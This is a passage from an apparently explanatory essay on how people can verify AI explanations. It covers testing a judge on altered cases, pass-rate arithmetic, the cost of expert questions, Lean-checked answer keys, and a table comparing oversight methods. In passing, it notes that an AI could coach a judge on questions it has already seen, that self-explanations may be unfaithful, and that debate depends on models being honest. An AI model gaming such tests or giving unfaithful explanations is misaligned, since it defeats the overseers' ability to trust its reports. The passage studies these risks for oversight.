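An examiner might ask for the sign of the earlier polynomial, x³ − x² − x + 1, at x = 0 and at x = −2. A judge who understood the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), would see that the squared factor is never negative, so the sign depends only on x + 1, and would answer "positive" and "negative". A judge who had learned the false factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², would answer "negative" both times and get the first one wrong. The test can therefore sometimes catch a bad explanation, as well as a judge who has not followed a good one. A wrong answer would not show whether the explanation or the judge was at fault, but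 in either case the judge should not accept the explanation yet.

Suppose the test has ten yes-or-no questions and the pass mark is eight. Someone who guesses every answer passes 5.5% of the time, and someone who answers 90% of such questions correctly passes 93% of the time. A judge with only partial understanding, who answers 70% correctly, still passes 38% of the time. A longer test would distinguish this judge from the better one more reliably, but it would take more work.

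Most of that effort goes into finding the right answers. If an expert needs an hour to write each question and establish its answer, a ten-question test for each of the 372 families in OpenAI's release would take 3,720 hours, or about two years of one person's work. The questions also become less useful once an AI has seen them, because it can prepare the judge for them without explaining anything else.

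In mathematics, the proof assistant Lean could reduce the expert work needed. An AI could alter a theorem's assumptions and supply a formal proof that the altered version holds or fails. The judge would predict which, and Lean would check the proof behind the answer key. Somebody would still have to confirm that the formal versions match the questions in English. When an AI explains its own behaviour, the answer key takes even less work to produce, because that behaviour supplies it, as in counterfactual simulation. Testing a legal opinion still requires expert time, and the test is impossible if no expert can settle the questions.

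The condition would also reject true claims. It would now exclude many of the October results, including some with Lean proofs, because hardly anybody understands them. It therefore suits only judges who have to adapt an explanation or answer for a decision, and each judge would need to pass only on the kinds of change she expects to deal with.

The table compares what the methods can establish for each of the four meanings of a correct explanation.

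| Method | The answer is true | The steps hold | The self-explanation is faithful | The judge understands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Yes, if the formal statement matches the claim | Yes for the formal proof, not for the written one | No | No |
| Training for readable solutions | Easier to check, with no error limit for people | Easier to check, with no error limit for people | No | Not tested |
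| Merlin-Arthur classifiers | Error rates measured on labelled examples | The part shown is evidence for the class, if the assumptions hold | Shows which part the verdict used, not how | No |
| Tests on internals | No | No | Can confirm or refute a named step in the cases tested | No |
| Disagreement resolution | Some evidence, if the models are honest | Only disputed points, and without a guarantee | No | No |
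| Testing the judge on new cases | Some evidence | Can expose some false steps | Some evidence, if the cases are the AI's own decisions | Yes, for the kinds of case tested |
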